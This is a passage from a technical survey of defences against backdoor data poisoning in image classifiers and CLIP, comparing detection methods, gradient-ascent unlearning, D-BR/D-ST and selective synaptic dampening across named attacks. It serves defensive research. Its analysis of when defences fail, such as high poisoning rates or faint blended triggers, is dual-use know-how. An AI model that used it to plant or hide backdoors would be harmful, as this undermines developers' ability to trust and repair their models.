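∇L(test) is the list of gradients of the loss on the test input, one for each weight, and ∇L(train) is the same for the training sample. H, the Hessian, describes how these gradients change as the weights change, and its inverse converts the training sample's gradients into an estimated shift of the weights. H is too big to compute exactly for a large network, so Li, Li and colleagues use an approximation called EK-FAC. In the formula above, a positive influence means the training sample supports the model's answer. Their published formula has a minus sign in front, but the results they describe fit the version without it.

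A poisoned sample should have a large positive influence on the mistake. In practice, simply picking the training samples with the highest influence worked poorly, because many clean samples also scored high. Li, Li and colleagues therefore measure how the influence changes when they alter the test input:

1. Compute the influence of every training sample on the model's wrong answer.
2. Make several altered copies of the test input. Each gets a random new label and a random image change, such as a blur, a rotation or a shift in colour.
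3. Compute the influence of every training sample on each altered copy, and subtract the original influence.
4. Flag the samples whose influence falls below a set threshold for nearly all the copies. Allowing one exception usually worked well.

A simplified example with two weights, leaving out H, shows why the influence of a poisoned sample falls. Suppose the gradients are (0.2, 1.0) for the test input, (0.1, 0.8) for a poisoned sample and (0.9, −0.1) for a clean one. Each sample's influence is the dot product of its gradients with the test input's, which is 0.82 for the poisoned sample and 0.08 for the clean one. When the test input gets a new label, its gradients become (0.3, −0.9). The poisoned sample's influence drops to −0.69, because it still pushes the model toward the attacker's answer, which now counts as wrong. The clean sample's influence rises to 0.36. Li, Li and colleagues call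 the large drop "influence collapse".

Changing the label and changing the image both improve detection. For BadNets on CIFAR-10, changing only the label found 97.5% of the poisoned samples, with a precision of 4.0%. Changing only the image found 68.9%, with a precision of 14.4%. Changing both found 99.1%, with a precision of 17.6%. The random image changes help because a clean sample's influence may fall by chance for one copy, but rarely does so for nearly all of them.

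### Comparison with five detectors

Li, Li and colleagues compared their method with five others on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, using a ResNet-18. The five were the two statistical detectors, EK-FAC on its own, another influence method called TRAK, and a frequency-based detector, which is a separate classifier trained on artificial examples to spot unusual patterns in an image's frequencies. The three attacks were BadNets, Witches' Brew (a clean-label attack without a fixed trigger), and an attack with a faint frequency-based trigger that covers the whole image. The table gives precision followed by the identified fraction on CIFAR-10, where 1% of the images were poisoned.

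| Detector | BadNets | Frequency trigger | Witches' Brew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 3.6% / 88.3% | 1.3% / 88.3% | 1.4% / 96.8% |
| Activation clustering | 2.2% / 94.9% | 2.2% / 99.1% | 2.1% / 93.4% |
| Frequency-based detector | 8.0% / 72.3% | 0.4% / 3.2% | 10.2% / 93.6% |
| TRAK | 1.9% / 93.6% | 1.4% / 70.6% | 1.0% / 49.8% |
| EK-FAC | 2.8% / 67.1% | 2.9% / 100% | 0.8% / 17.4% |
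| Δ-Influence | 17.6% / 99.1% | 13.3% / 100% | 3.3% / 19.4% |

Δ-Influence was clearly the best on the first two attacks, but its precision was low. For BadNets, it flagged roughly 2,800 images to find 496 of the 500 poisoned ones. Activation clustering flagged about 21,500, or 43% of the training set, about what one would expect if it had flagged the smaller group in every class. The near-perfect result from 2018 came from handwritten digits, which are simpler images, and every class contained poison, so there were no clean classes to flag by mistake.

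On Witches' Brew, the frequency-based detector had three times the precision of Δ-Influence and almost five times the identified fraction, although Li, Li and colleagues claim that their method consistently has the highest precision. They argue that only a few samples make this attack work. The attack stopped working when they removed the samples flagged by Δ-Influence and retrained, but it still succeeded every time when they removed only the poisoned samples that Δ-Influence had missed. For Witches' Brew, the identified fraction is therefore a poor guide to whether removal will succeed.

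On CIFAR-100, Δ-Influence had the highest precision for all three attacks, from 2.1% for Witches' Brew to 37.3% for BadNets. Having more known misclassified test inputs also helps. On ImageNette with BadNets, precision rose from 49.0% with one to 66.7% with five, but only to 67.2% with ten. The identified fraction was 100% in all three cases.

These figures may be somewhat optimistic for all the detectors, because Li, Li and colleagues tuned the detection thresholds on a validation set to balance correct and false flags. That tuning requires knowing which samples are poisoned, so a developer facing an unknown attack would have to guess the thresholds.

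A developer who has found a poisoned training sample might want to start the trace from it instead of from a misclassified test input. Li, Li and colleagues say this can work for BadNets and the frequency trigger, whose patterns are the same in training and testing. For Witches' Brew on CIFAR-10, this approach found only 8.4% of the poisoned samples, and the attack still worked after retraining.

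### What each detector needs

None of the four main methods requires images known to be clean, but they all need the full training data and a network that has learned the backdoor.

| Detector | What else the developer needs | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Activation clustering | A rule for deciding which groups contain poison | Flags large parts of clean classes |
| Spectral signatures | An upper limit on the number of poisoned samples | Flags outliers in every class and misses weakly learned poison |
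| FCT | A transformation that disrupts the trigger | Misses poison beyond its quota, or fills the quota with clean samples |
| Δ-Influence | At least one input misclassified because of the poison | Finds nearly all the poison in trigger attacks, with many clean samples |

The right choice depends partly on what the developer does with the flagged set. False flags do little harm if the developer only discards the samples, as Zhao and Wressnegger do, but other recent work passes them to an unlearning method. *Unlearning-Enhanced Website Fingerprinting Attack* (2025) does this for a classifier that infers from network traffic which websites people visit. Its detection module is designed to split the data so that the flagged set affects training much as the true poison does and the rest affects it much as clean data would. Li, Li and colleagues used their flagged sets for retraining and for four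 unlearning methods that need less computation, including selective synaptic dampening. Wrongly flagged clean images reduced accuracy much more after dampening than after retraining.

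## Reversing training on the flagged samples

The most direct way to use the flagged samples is to run gradient ascent on them. Anti-backdoor learning does this in its second stage, and later methods mostly try to keep the same procedure stable.

### The formula and the schedule

In the second stage, Li and colleagues minimise

loss = average loss on the rest of the data − average loss on the flagged set

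The first term is ordinary training, and the minus sign reverses training on the flagged samples. In the first stage, a threshold holds each sample's loss near 0.5. The second stage has no threshold, so Li and colleagues call it global gradient ascent.

The published formula switches from the first stage to the second at epoch 20 of 100. The experiments used a different schedule, which appears only in the appendix:

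1. Train for 20 epochs with local gradient ascent, then flag the 1% of samples with the lowest loss.
2. Train normally for 60 epochs on the full training set, with random cropping, flipping and masking of the images, to recover clean accuracy.
3. Apply global gradient ascent for 20 epochs with a step size of 0.0001, a thousandth of the step size in the first 20 epochs on CIFAR-10.

The 60 epochs of ordinary training include the poisoned images, so the network can learn the backdoor before the method removes it. Despite its name, anti-backdoor learning is therefore closer to repair than to prevention. A developer could apply the last step to a finished model, using flagged samples from any source.

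The epoch at which samples are flagged has little effect on the final attack success rate. Flagging them at epoch 10, 30 or 40 instead of epoch 20 changed the rate by at most seven percentage points across four attacks.

Li and colleagues also published their code, with a log of a BadNets run that differs from the paper. The step size for ascent is 0.0005, and the log shows only four epochs of ascent. Before that, each epoch of ordinary training used 774 batches of 64 images, which matches the 49,500 unflagged images (the full 50,000 would need 782 batches). The attack success rate stayed at 100% during that training, so leaving out the flagged images did not weaken the backdoor.

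It is also unclear whether the ascent step uses both terms of the formula. The log has a progress line every 200 batches during ordinary training but none during ascent. This may be because the program goes through only the 500 flagged images, which fill eight batches, or because it doesn't print progress during ascent. Chen, Wu and Wang likewise describe the method as pure unlearning. But BackdoorBench's *defense.abl*, the documentation of a separate implementation, lists a step that unlearns the flagged data and learns the rest. Users of that implementation can also set the number of epochs and the step size for each stage, so two studies that report results for "anti-backdoor learning" may have used rather different procedures.

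### A slow start and no natural end

The gradient for a flagged sample again has size 1 − p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the sample's label. After ordinary training, p is almost 1 for a patched image labeled "airplane", so the gradient is tiny at first and grows as the network unlearns the image.

| Loss on a flagged image | Probability of its label | Size of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
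| 0.0007 | 0.9993 | 0.0007 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4.2 | 0.015 | 0.985 |
| 30 | about 10⁻¹³ | almost 1 |

Ordinary training slows down as the loss approaches zero, because the gradient shrinks. Gradient ascent on the flagged samples doesn't slow down this way, because the gradient stays near 1. The loss also has no upper limit, so the training objective has no minimum to converge to.

Gradient ascent can make little progress for many steps before the flagged label's probability suddenly collapses, which makes it hard to choose the number of steps in advance. Suppose a network has only two classes, and each step lowers the flagged label's score, relative to the other class, by 1 − p, where p is the label's probability. Starting from p = 0.9993, it takes about 1,430 steps to reach p = 0.5, but only about nine more to reach p = 0.0007. The numbers will differ in a real network, where one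 step changes many weights that all the patched images share, but the developer still faces the same problem.

The published code of Li and colleagues includes a short demonstration, which applies ascent to a backdoored CIFAR-10 network using 500 flagged images.

| Ascent epochs | Attack success rate | Average loss on triggered test images | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.99% | 0.0007 | 82.8% |
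| 1 | 47.1% | 4.2 | 83.0% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 15.4 | 82.5% |
| 3 | 1.5% | 22.2 | 82.2% |
| 4 | 0.7% | 26.8 | 82.0% |
| 5 | 0.5% | 30.4 | 81.9% |

The loss rose much more in the second epoch than in the first, as expected from the gradients. After that it rose more slowly, which the gradients do not explain, so there must have been another cause. It was still rising when the demonstration ended, and clean accuracy had dropped by about one percentage point.

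These figures also suggest that ascent removed the backdoor and also trained the network to treat the patch as evidence against "airplane". A loss of 30.4 corresponds to a probability of about 6 in 100 trillion for "airplane", far lower than a network unaffected by the patch would assign. If such a network's 18% of errors were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, it would classify about 2% of non-airplane images as airplanes, but this network did so for only 0.5% of the patched ones.

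### How 500 images can outweigh the missed poison

If 10% of the training images are poisoned and 1% are flagged, at least 4,500 poisoned images remain in the data that the formula treats as clean. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the network keeps learning from them during the second stage. The flagged images can still outweigh them because both terms of the formula are averages. Each flagged image has a weight of 1/500 and each other image 1/49,500, so one flagged image counts as much as 99 others.

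If every flagged image is poisoned, the flagged set pushes against the backdoor with a total weight of 1. The weight pushing the other way is

weight of missed poison = missed poisoned samples ÷ all unflagged samples

At a poisoning rate of 10%, this is 4,500 ÷ 49,500, or 0.09. At 50% it is 0.49, and at 70% it is 0.70. If the network has learned all the poisoned images about equally well, the net push against the backdoor is 0.91, 0.51 and 0.30 at these rates. The push shrinks as the poisoning rate rises, but it would reach zero only if the unflagged data contained no clean images.

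Li and colleagues do not give this calculation, but they tested the method at these poisoning rates, flagging 1% of CIFAR-10 each time. The table shows the attack success rate after removal. Unlike the other three attacks, Dynamic gives each image a different trigger.

| Poisoning rate | Weight of missed poison | BadNets | Trojan | Blend | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | at most 0.01 | 3.01% | 3.16% | 8.58% | 13.36% |
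| 10% | 0.09 | 3.04% | 3.81% | 16.23% | 18.46% |
| 50% | 0.49 | 4.98% | 16.11% | 27.28% | 25.74% |
| 70% | 0.70 | 5.02% | 29.29% | 62.28% | 69.36% |

For all four attacks, removal gets worse as the weight of the missed poison grows. The weights can't explain why BadNets barely changes while Blend and Dynamic mostly survive at 70%. BadNets may differ because every image contains the same patch, so unlearning it on 500 images also unlearns it on the others. With Dynamic, the network may unlearn the flagged images but keep the backdoor for other versions of the trigger. Something similar may happen with Blend, because its faint pattern looks different against each picture. Li and colleagues did not test this explanation.

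The table also fits a different explanation for the trend. If the code applies ascent only to the flagged images, the missed poisoned images do not counteract the removal. But a higher poisoning rate may make the network learn the backdoor more firmly beforehand, so that ascent starts with a smaller gradient and makes less progress in 20 epochs.

Li and colleagues call the method effective against Trojan, Blend and Dynamic at poisoning rates of up to 50%. That description is generous, since an attack that works on a quarter of triggered inputs is still useful to an attacker. They also reasonably point out that nobody should train a model on data that are 70% poisoned. At 50% poisoning, removing the backdoor lowered clean accuracy by roughly two to five percentage points.

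### Results on ten attacks

In the main experiment, Li and colleagues tested ten attacks separately, each time poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 and training a small network on it. The average attack success rate was 97.73% without a defence and 7.69% with anti-backdoor learning. Neural attention distillation, the best of three rival defences, fine-tunes the backdoored network on a small set of clean images with guidance from a second network. It lowered the average only to 20.40%, even though it was given 5% of the training data in clean form and anti-backdoor learning had no images known to be clean.

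| Attack | After attention distillation | After anti-backdoor learning |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 3.56% | 3.04% |
| Trojan | 18.16% | 3.81% |
| Blend | 4.56% | 16.23% |
| Dynamic | 22.50% | 18.46% |
| SIG | 1.92% | 0.09% |
| Clean-label | 16.11% | 0% |
| Feature collision | 58.68% | 0.08% |
| Deep feature space | 35.21% | 5.33% |
| Latent backdoor | 10.16% | 0.06% |
| Composite | 33.11% | 29.81% |

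Blend, Dynamic and the composite attack, which builds its trigger out of ordinary image content, accounted for most of the remaining attack success. The average success rate for the other seven attacks was 1.8%. Results were similar on the other datasets, where the average fell from 99.38% to 7.27% over five attacks on GTSRB and from 99.63% to 6.00% over four attacks on the ImageNet subset. Blend had the highest remaining success rate on both, at 24.59% and 21.42%.

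Li and colleagues suspect that Blend is difficult because its pattern mixes with the background and resembles something that clean images might contain. They say this makes the poisoned images harder both to flag and to unlearn. In another experiment, they used Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs a likely trigger from the model itself, to produce 500 trigger patterns from 500 clean images, and then applied ascent to those patterns. This reduced Blend's success rate to 1.17% and lowered clean accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. Ascent can therefore remove the Blend backdoor when it gets suitable samples, which suggests that unlearning is not the main problem. The weak result in the main experiment probably comes from the choice of flagged images, the poison left in the rest of the data, or both.

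Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 averaged 83.55% without a defence and 84.76% with anti-backdoor learning. The defended networks trained with random changes to the images for 60 epochs, while the undefended ones trained without them because such changes can weaken the attacks. The higher accuracy is therefore not evidence that removing a backdoor makes a network more accurate. On GTSRB, average clean accuracy fell from 96.80% to 95.25% with the defence.

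### Alternating ascent with ordinary training

Chen, Wu and Wang compared three ways of repairing a backdoored network over 20 epochs. Gradient ascent on the flagged images alone reduced the attack success rate, but clean accuracy kept falling, so the result depended heavily on when they stopped. Ordinary training on images judged clean preserved clean accuracy but hardly weakened the backdoor. Alternating between the two reduced the attack success rate while preserving clean accuracy, and the results became more stable as training went on.

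They call the alternating method D-BR, for distinguishment and backdoor removal. It starts from the three-way split described earlier, into supposedly clean, flagged and uncertain images. Each round has two steps:

1. Unlearn for one epoch by raising the average loss on the flagged images.
2. Relearn for one epoch by lowering the average loss on the supposedly clean images.

The repair does not use the uncertain images, whereas the formula in anti-backdoor learning treats every unflagged image as clean. In the BadNets test with ResNet-18, nearly all the poisoned images that D-BR had not flagged were in the uncertain group, so leaving that group out kept them from reinforcing the backdoor.

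Chen, Wu and Wang tested D-BR and anti-backdoor learning on the same seven attacks, so their comparison is also an outside test of anti-backdoor learning. They used CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 and a poisoning rate of 10%. Before removal, the average attack success rate was 97.29% and the average clean accuracy was 92.46%. Each cell gives the attack success rate after removal, followed by clean accuracy.

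| Attack | Anti-backdoor learning | D-BR |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, one target class | 0.19% / 89.36% | 0.40% / 92.83% |
| BadNets, each class moved to the next | 78.16% / 79.91% | 0.56% / 92.61% |
| Trojan | 0.23% / 90.18% | 0.76% / 92.21% |
| Blend, strip pattern | 0.22% / 58.46% | 0.06% / 92.40% |
| Blend, kitty pattern | 2.27% / 79.20% | 0.14% / 92.11% |
| SIG | 98.84% / 79.94% | 0.24% / 92.73% |
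| Clean-label | 0.31% / 84.39% | 0.00% / 92.08% |
| Average | 25.75% / 80.21% | 0.31% / 92.42% |

Anti-backdoor learning did much worse here than in the original paper. It barely changed the success rate of SIG, which Li and colleagues had reduced to 0.09%, and it lowered clean accuracy by 13 percentage points. Both results would follow if most of the flagged images were clean, because gradient ascent on them would damage ordinary classification and leave the backdoor intact. The same may have happened with the version of BadNets that relabels each class as the next, since networks learn such attacks slowly.

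The Blend results point to a different failure. A method without a stopping point can easily remove too little on one network and too much on another, even with the same number of epochs. On Blend, Li and colleagues kept clean accuracy almost unchanged but left an attack success rate of 16%. Chen, Wu and Wang removed the attack but, with the strip pattern, lost more than a third of the network's clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, anti-backdoor learning reduced the average attack success rate to 0.01% but lowered clean accuracy from 74.43% to 57.69%. Mistaken flags may also have contributed to these results.

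Chen, Wu and Wang had less reason to tune this method carefully because it was a rival to their own. Still, their comparison shows that the original settings do not work reliably on a different network.

D-BR reduced the average attack success rate on CIFAR-100 to 0.07%, with a clean accuracy of 73.36%. In the tests with clean-label attacks, at most 500 of the 2,500 flagged images were poisoned, so D-BR reversed training on at least 2,000 clean images. Surprisingly, clean accuracy dropped by only a little more than one percentage point, presumably because relearning on the supposedly clean images repaired the damage after each round.

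Relearning gives the network no direct information about how to classify a patched dog, because the supposedly clean images contain almost no triggers. Each round of unlearning still raises the loss on the flagged images without limit. Li and colleagues evaluate their method by attack success rate and clean accuracy, as do Chen, Wu and Wang, but neither metric measures whether the network classifies patched images correctly.

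### Training a new network on the split

A developer can train a new network from the same split instead of repairing the backdoored one. Chen, Wu and Wang's method for this, D-ST (distinguishment and secure training), applies gradient ascent only to the classifier, the part of the network that turns features into class scores.

First, D-ST trains the rest of the network to produce useful features. It makes two altered versions of each image, for instance by cropping, and trains the network to give both similar features. Contrastive learning, as this is called, needs no labels, so the false label on a patched dog has no influence. For the supposedly clean images, D-ST also uses the labels and brings the features of images in the same class closer together.

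D-ST then trains the classifier on those features with the loss

loss = average loss on the clean set − λ × average loss on the flagged set

where λ (lambda) sets the strength of ascent. The formula in anti-backdoor learning corresponds to λ = 1. Chen, Wu and Wang tried 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and found that every value above zero reduced the attack success rate, but that larger values tended to reduce clean accuracy. They chose 0.001. Their explanation is that unlearning goes faster than relearning, so a large λ makes training concentrate on the flagged images. This fits the gradients, since a flagged image keeps pushing at nearly full strength after the network has unlearned it, while a clean image pushes less and less as the network learns it.

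On CIFAR-10, D-ST left an average attack success rate of 1.21% and a clean accuracy of 91.66%. An earlier method, which also learns features without labels but selects trustworthy samples by their loss, left an attack success rate of 96.40% in the same test. Chen, Wu and Wang attribute the earlier method's failure to poor sample selection.

Ascent on the classifier is not enough to remove the backdoor if the features already carry it. Chen, Wu and Wang used all the labels, including those of flagged images, to learn the features, and then trained the classifier with the same loss. The attack success rate stayed below 1% for the five dirty-label attacks but was 99.77% and 98.34% for the two clean-label attacks. With D-ST's own features, the clean-label rates fell to 0% and 6.40%.

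Repairing the backdoored network still worked better on average than training a new one. D-BR had a lower attack success rate than D-ST on CIFAR-10 and higher clean accuracy on both datasets, by more than five percentage points on CIFAR-100. This is probably because D-ST makes little use of the uncertain images' labels, most of which are correct, while the network that D-BR repairs has already learned from them.

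### Penalising changes to the weights

Another way to control ascent is to make it costly to change the weights. Niu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Unified Robustness Against Both Backdoor and Adversarial Attacks*, use ascent as the last step of a longer repair and minimise

loss = −(average loss on the flagged set) + β × sum of (importance × distance moved)

The sum runs over all the weights. The distance is how far a weight has moved from its value in the backdoored network, and β (beta) sets the strength of the penalty. The importance of a weight is the absolute value of the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight, so the penalty is greatest for the weights to which the loss is most sensitive.

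Measuring the importance of weights on clean images would protect those needed for ordinary classification. The published formula instead appears to use the poisoned images, which would protect the weights that the backdoor relies on most. This may be only a matter of notation, but anyone implementing the method should check the formula against the code.

The penalty also doesn't cap how far a weight can move. For a fixed importance, it pulls the weight back with the same force however far it has moved, so the weight keeps moving if ascent pushes harder. The penalty therefore has more effect on which weights change than on how far they change.

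Niu and colleagues start with a backdoored model and a random 10% of the training data, which may include poisoned images. They first fine-tune the model on adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to make the model misclassify them. In a backdoored model, these images have features similar to those of triggered images, so training on them with correct labels weakens the backdoor. They then use the repaired model to help find the poisoned images, and run gradient ascent on those. When the sample contained 500 poisoned images, they found 499 for the BadNets attack and all 500 for Blend and SIG.

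Ascent contributed little to the final result because there was little left to remove. Against Blend on CIFAR-10, an earlier version of the method without ascent reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.15%. Adding ascent lowered it to 0.48%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.88% to 90.61%. Penalised ascent can therefore make use of poisoned images that a developer would otherwise discard, with little loss of clean accuracy, but these results do not show how well it would remove an intact backdoor. Niu and colleagues also report no comparison with unpenalised ascent.

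### When ascent moves the trigger to another class

*Don't Shift the Trigger* (2026) reports that plain gradient ascent redirects the trigger's effect to other classes instead of eliminating it, a problem it calls trigger shifting. The attack success rate can then be close to zero even though the trigger still controls the model's prediction.

The gradient of cross-entropy may explain how this can happen. An ascent step lowers the flagged label's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is that label's probability, and raises every other class's score in proportion to its own probability. Suppose the network gives a patched dog image a probability of 0.90 for "airplane", 0.06 for "bird", 0.03 for "ship" and 0.01 for "dog". If the step acts directly on the scores, it lowers "airplane" by 0.10 units and raises "bird" by 0.06, "ship" by 0.03 and "dog" by 0.01. The true class gets the smallest increase,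 and "bird" moves further ahead of "ship" and "dog" with each step.

Patched images of different classes have similar features in a backdoored network, so many of them may have the same second most likely class. If that class is "bird", ascent can replace the rule "patch means airplane" with "patch means bird". The ascent term uses only the false label, so it does not push the network towards the correct one.

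*Don't Shift the Trigger* proposes robust gradient ascent, which adds a penalty that adjusts during training to limit the ascent and prevent excessive unlearning. In its experiments, this removed backdoors and preserved the model's usefulness. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026), which presents a competing method, also describes robust gradient ascent as more stable than plain gradient ascent, with less risk of trigger shifting. However, it criticizes the method for still working indirectly, by raising a loss, without explicitly removing the trigger's influence on the answer.

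Ascent is also unstable on larger models. *Backdoor Unlearning by Linear Task Decomposition* (2025) tested it on CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Ascent on images with the true trigger worked well, even against BadCLIP, an attack designed to resist removal, although earlier work had found ascent ineffective. But the results got worse when training continued. When the trigger had to be reconstructed, ascent often lowered clean accuracy substantially while removing the backdoor. The paper's own method, which restricts the repair to a specific direction of change in the weights, gave steadier results as training went on and when the reconstructed trigger was inexact.

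## Dampening the weights that the flagged samples depend on

Selective synaptic dampening removes a backdoor without further training. It finds the weights that matter much more to the flagged samples than to the training data as a whole, and shrinks each of them once. *Fast Machine Unlearning Without Retraining Through Selective Synaptic Dampening* (Foster, Schoepf and Brintrup, 2023) introduced the method to handle privacy requests. In one test, the method made a network trained on CIFAR-100 forget the class "rocket" by changing only 1.7% of the weights. Accuracy on rockets fell from 80.9% to zero, and accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.3% to 74.5%.

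Goel and colleagues later applied dampening to poisoned models. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it was the only method they tested that removed a backdoor when most of the poisoned samples were still unidentified. It took less than two minutes on average, compared with 50 minutes for retraining.

### Measuring how much each weight matters

The method rates each weight by its diagonal Fisher information, which is the average squared gradient of the loss:

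importance of a weight on a set of samples = average over the samples of (gradient of the loss with respect to that weight)²

The gradients need squaring before they are averaged because by the end of training they largely cancel out. Suppose four images have gradients of 0.3, −0.3, 0.1 and −0.1 for a certain weight. The average gradient is zero, even though the network's output on each image depends on the weight. The average squared gradient is 0.05, which reflects that dependence.

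The full Fisher information is a matrix with an entry for every pair of weights, which is 121 trillion entries for a network with 11 million weights. The diagonal has only one entry per weight, so it takes little computation, but it leaves out how weights act together.

Foster and colleagues justify the measure by its link to the curvature of the loss, meaning how steeply the loss rises as a weight moves away from its trained value. That link holds only for small changes, but the method shrinks some weights almost to zero, so the importances only roughly indicate the effect of shrinking them.

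Squared gradients could also be misleading when the network has learned the backdoor much better than the ordinary task. As with gradient ascent, a sample's gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability of its label. Take a poisoned image with p = 0.999 and a clean one with p = 0.9 that depend on a weight in the same way. The clean image's gradient is 100 times larger, and its squared gradient is 10,000 times larger. A weight that mainly serves the trigger might therefore look unimportant for the flagged samples if some harder clean images also depend on it slightly.

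### From deleting weights to shrinking them

Foster and colleagues begin with the simplest rule, which zeroes every weight that has any importance for the flagged samples. This would remove their influence but also ruin the network, because it uses many of the same weights to classify a dog with the patch and a dog without it.

A stricter rule compares each weight's importance on the two groups of data:

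importance ratio = importance on the flagged set ÷ importance on the remaining data

It sets a weight to zero only if the ratio exceeds a threshold α (alpha). The drawback is that a weight barely above the threshold gets the same treatment as one far above it. The final rule therefore multiplies each weight above the threshold by

min(λ × importance on all the data ÷ importance on the flagged set, 1)

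λ (lambda) controls how much of the weight remains, and the upper limit of 1 prevents a large λ from making weights bigger. For ResNet-18 on the CIFAR datasets, Foster and colleagues used α = 10 and λ = 1. The table shows the rule applied to three invented weights.

| Original weight | Importance ratio | New weight with α = 10, λ = 1 | New weight with α = 10, λ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 50 | 0.016 | 0.08 |
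| −0.6 | 12 | −0.05 | −0.25 |
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With λ = 1, the first weight shrinks to 1/50 of its original value and the second to 1/12. The third is below the threshold and does not change. Raising λ to 5 selects the same two weights but shrinks them less, to 5/50 and 5/12 of their original values.

At the settings Foster and colleagues usually use, the final rule is close to deletion, although they present it as a graded alternative. A weight just above the threshold loses 90% of its value, while one just below it loses nothing. The transition is smooth only when λ is at least α. When λ is larger than α, λ becomes the real threshold, because weights with ratios between the two are multiplied by 1. Goel and colleagues found that λ should be tuned relative to α, and tried values from a tenth of α to ten times α. Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, a paper on a successor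 to the method, keep λ at 1 because earlier tests had found that changing it made no significant difference.

The final rule also uses all the training data as the reference, including the flagged samples. The developer can then compute the reference importances once, store them and discard the data. Computing these importances took 84% of the method's computing time in one test by Foster and colleagues. A developer who later finds more poisoned samples needs to compute importances only for those. Including the flagged samples in the reference hardly affects the ratios as long as they are a small part of the data.

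Dampening never changes the sign of a weight, so it can only weaken the weights that link the patch to "airplane", whereas gradient ascent can turn that link into one against "airplane". Dampening reduces clean accuracy mostly because it selects the wrong weights. Schoepf and colleagues suspect that many of these errors happen when the estimated importance on all the data is close to zero. Suppose a weight has an importance of 0.002 on the flagged set and 0.001 on all the data, a ratio of 2. If the second value is underestimated as 0.0001, the ratio becomes 20, and the method removes 95% of a weight that the network needs.

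The threshold α can also matter a great deal. When Foster and colleagues made the CIFAR-100 network forget the class "baby" with α = 10, accuracy on the other classes fell from 76.4% to 44.1%. With α = 20, it fell only to 73.0%, and the network still forgot the class completely.

### Why missed poison does little harm

In the running example, the attacker has poisoned 500 of the 50,000 images in CIFAR-10, and the developer has flagged 50 of those 500. The reference data contain all 500. Because these images depend on the trigger weights, including them could protect those weights from dampening. Schoepf and colleagues argue that this effect is small because the method averages importance over the whole training set.

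Suppose a trigger weight has an average importance of 1 on poisoned images and 0.001 on clean ones. Its importance on all the data is

0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.011

The ratio is therefore about 91, compared with 1,000 if the reference data contained only clean images. The poisoned images account for about nine-tenths of this weight's reference importance, but the ratio is still far above a threshold of 10. A weight that matters equally to poisoned and clean images has a ratio of 1 whether or not the reference data contains poison.

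The number of flagged images does not appear in this calculation. If the 50 flagged images are representative, their average importance should be close to the average for all 500, so the method should select roughly the same weights as it would if all 500 had been flagged. Unlike retraining, dampening uses the 450 missed images only to compute an average, so the network can't relearn the backdoor from them.

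### How the poisoning rate limits the ratio

The same calculation shows when dampening is likely to fail. Let P be a weight's average importance on poisoned samples, C its average importance on clean samples, and r the poisoning rate. If the flagged samples are typical of the poison, then

importance ratio = P ÷ (r × P + (1 − r) × C)

The ratio is highest when a weight serves only the trigger and clean samples do not use it at all. C is then zero and the ratio is 1 ÷ r, which is 100 at a poisoning rate of 1% and 10 at a rate of 10%. Some weights may exceed these limits by chance if the flagged set is small and its samples depend on them unusually strongly.

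With α = 10, the method would therefore select no trigger weights at a poisoning rate of 10%, apart from such chance cases. The developer could lower α, but the method would then also select weights needed for ordinary classification. The weights that help the network recognise airplanes are especially at risk, because every flagged image has the label "airplane". If a weight matters equally to all images with that label and not at all to the others, its ratio is 1 divided by the share of images labelled "airplane". The table compares this ratio with that of a weight that only the trigger uses, assuming that the attacker picks images at random from all ten classes.

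| Poisoning rate | Ratio of a trigger-only weight | Ratio of an airplane-only weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 500 | 9.8 |
| 1% | 100 | 9.2 |
| 10% | 10 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 2 | 1.8 |

At a 1% poisoning rate, any threshold between 9.2 and 100 separates the two weights. At 10% the threshold must lie between 5.3 and 10, and at 50% almost no threshold works. Real weights serve several purposes, which makes them even harder to separate. Goel and colleagues poisoned at most 2% of the data, as did Schoepf and colleagues on the CIFAR datasets, so their results are weak evidence of how well dampening works at the 10% rate used in many tests of anti-backdoor learning.

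These limits assume that the program squares the gradient of each sample separately. In their appendix, Foster and colleagues count one backward pass (one computation of gradients) per batch, which suggests that the program averages the gradients in a batch and then squares the average. This changes the limits considerably.

Poisoned images tend to push a trigger weight in the same direction, so averaging over a batch of flagged images does not reduce the gradient. In an ordinary batch with 1% poison, the average is only about a hundredth as large, and its square about a ten-thousandth. For identical gradients and batches of B images, the limit becomes

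1 ÷ (r² + r × (1 − r) ÷ B)

where the second term allows for random variation in the number of poisoned images per batch. With 512 images per batch, the size that Goel and colleagues used, the limit rises from 100 to about 8,400 at a poisoning rate of 1%, and from 10 to about 98 at a rate of 10%. Dampening could then still find the trigger weights at 10%.

However, averaging may also lead the method to select unrelated weights. When the gradients in a batch point in random directions, averaging them over B images makes the expected square about B times smaller. If the developer has flagged only 50 images, they form a single batch of 50, while the reference batches have 512. An ordinary weight can have a ratio of about 10 because of this difference in batch size alone. The papers do not discuss this problem. A developer could avoid it by squaring the gradients one sample at a time, or by using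 the same batch size for both sets.

### Triggers and swapped labels

Goel and colleagues also tested dampening on a manipulation without a trigger, in the interclass confusion test. They picked two similar classes (cats and dogs in CIFAR-10, maple and oak trees in CIFAR-100) and gave half of the training images in each class the label of the other. A network trained on such data tends to confuse the two classes, and the aim of the repair is to classify new images from both correctly.

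Dampening removed the white-patch backdoor even when only 10% of the poisoned samples were identified, but it lowered clean accuracy. On the CIFAR-10 confusion test, it never did better than the unrepaired network at any identified fraction or with any settings Goel and colleagues tried. Dampening also failed on CIFAR-100.

They suspected that the trigger depends heavily on a few weights, while the confusion is spread over many. To check this, they plotted the importance ratios of all the weights. A few weights had extreme ratios for the trigger, some around 800, whereas no ratio reached 200 for the confusion.

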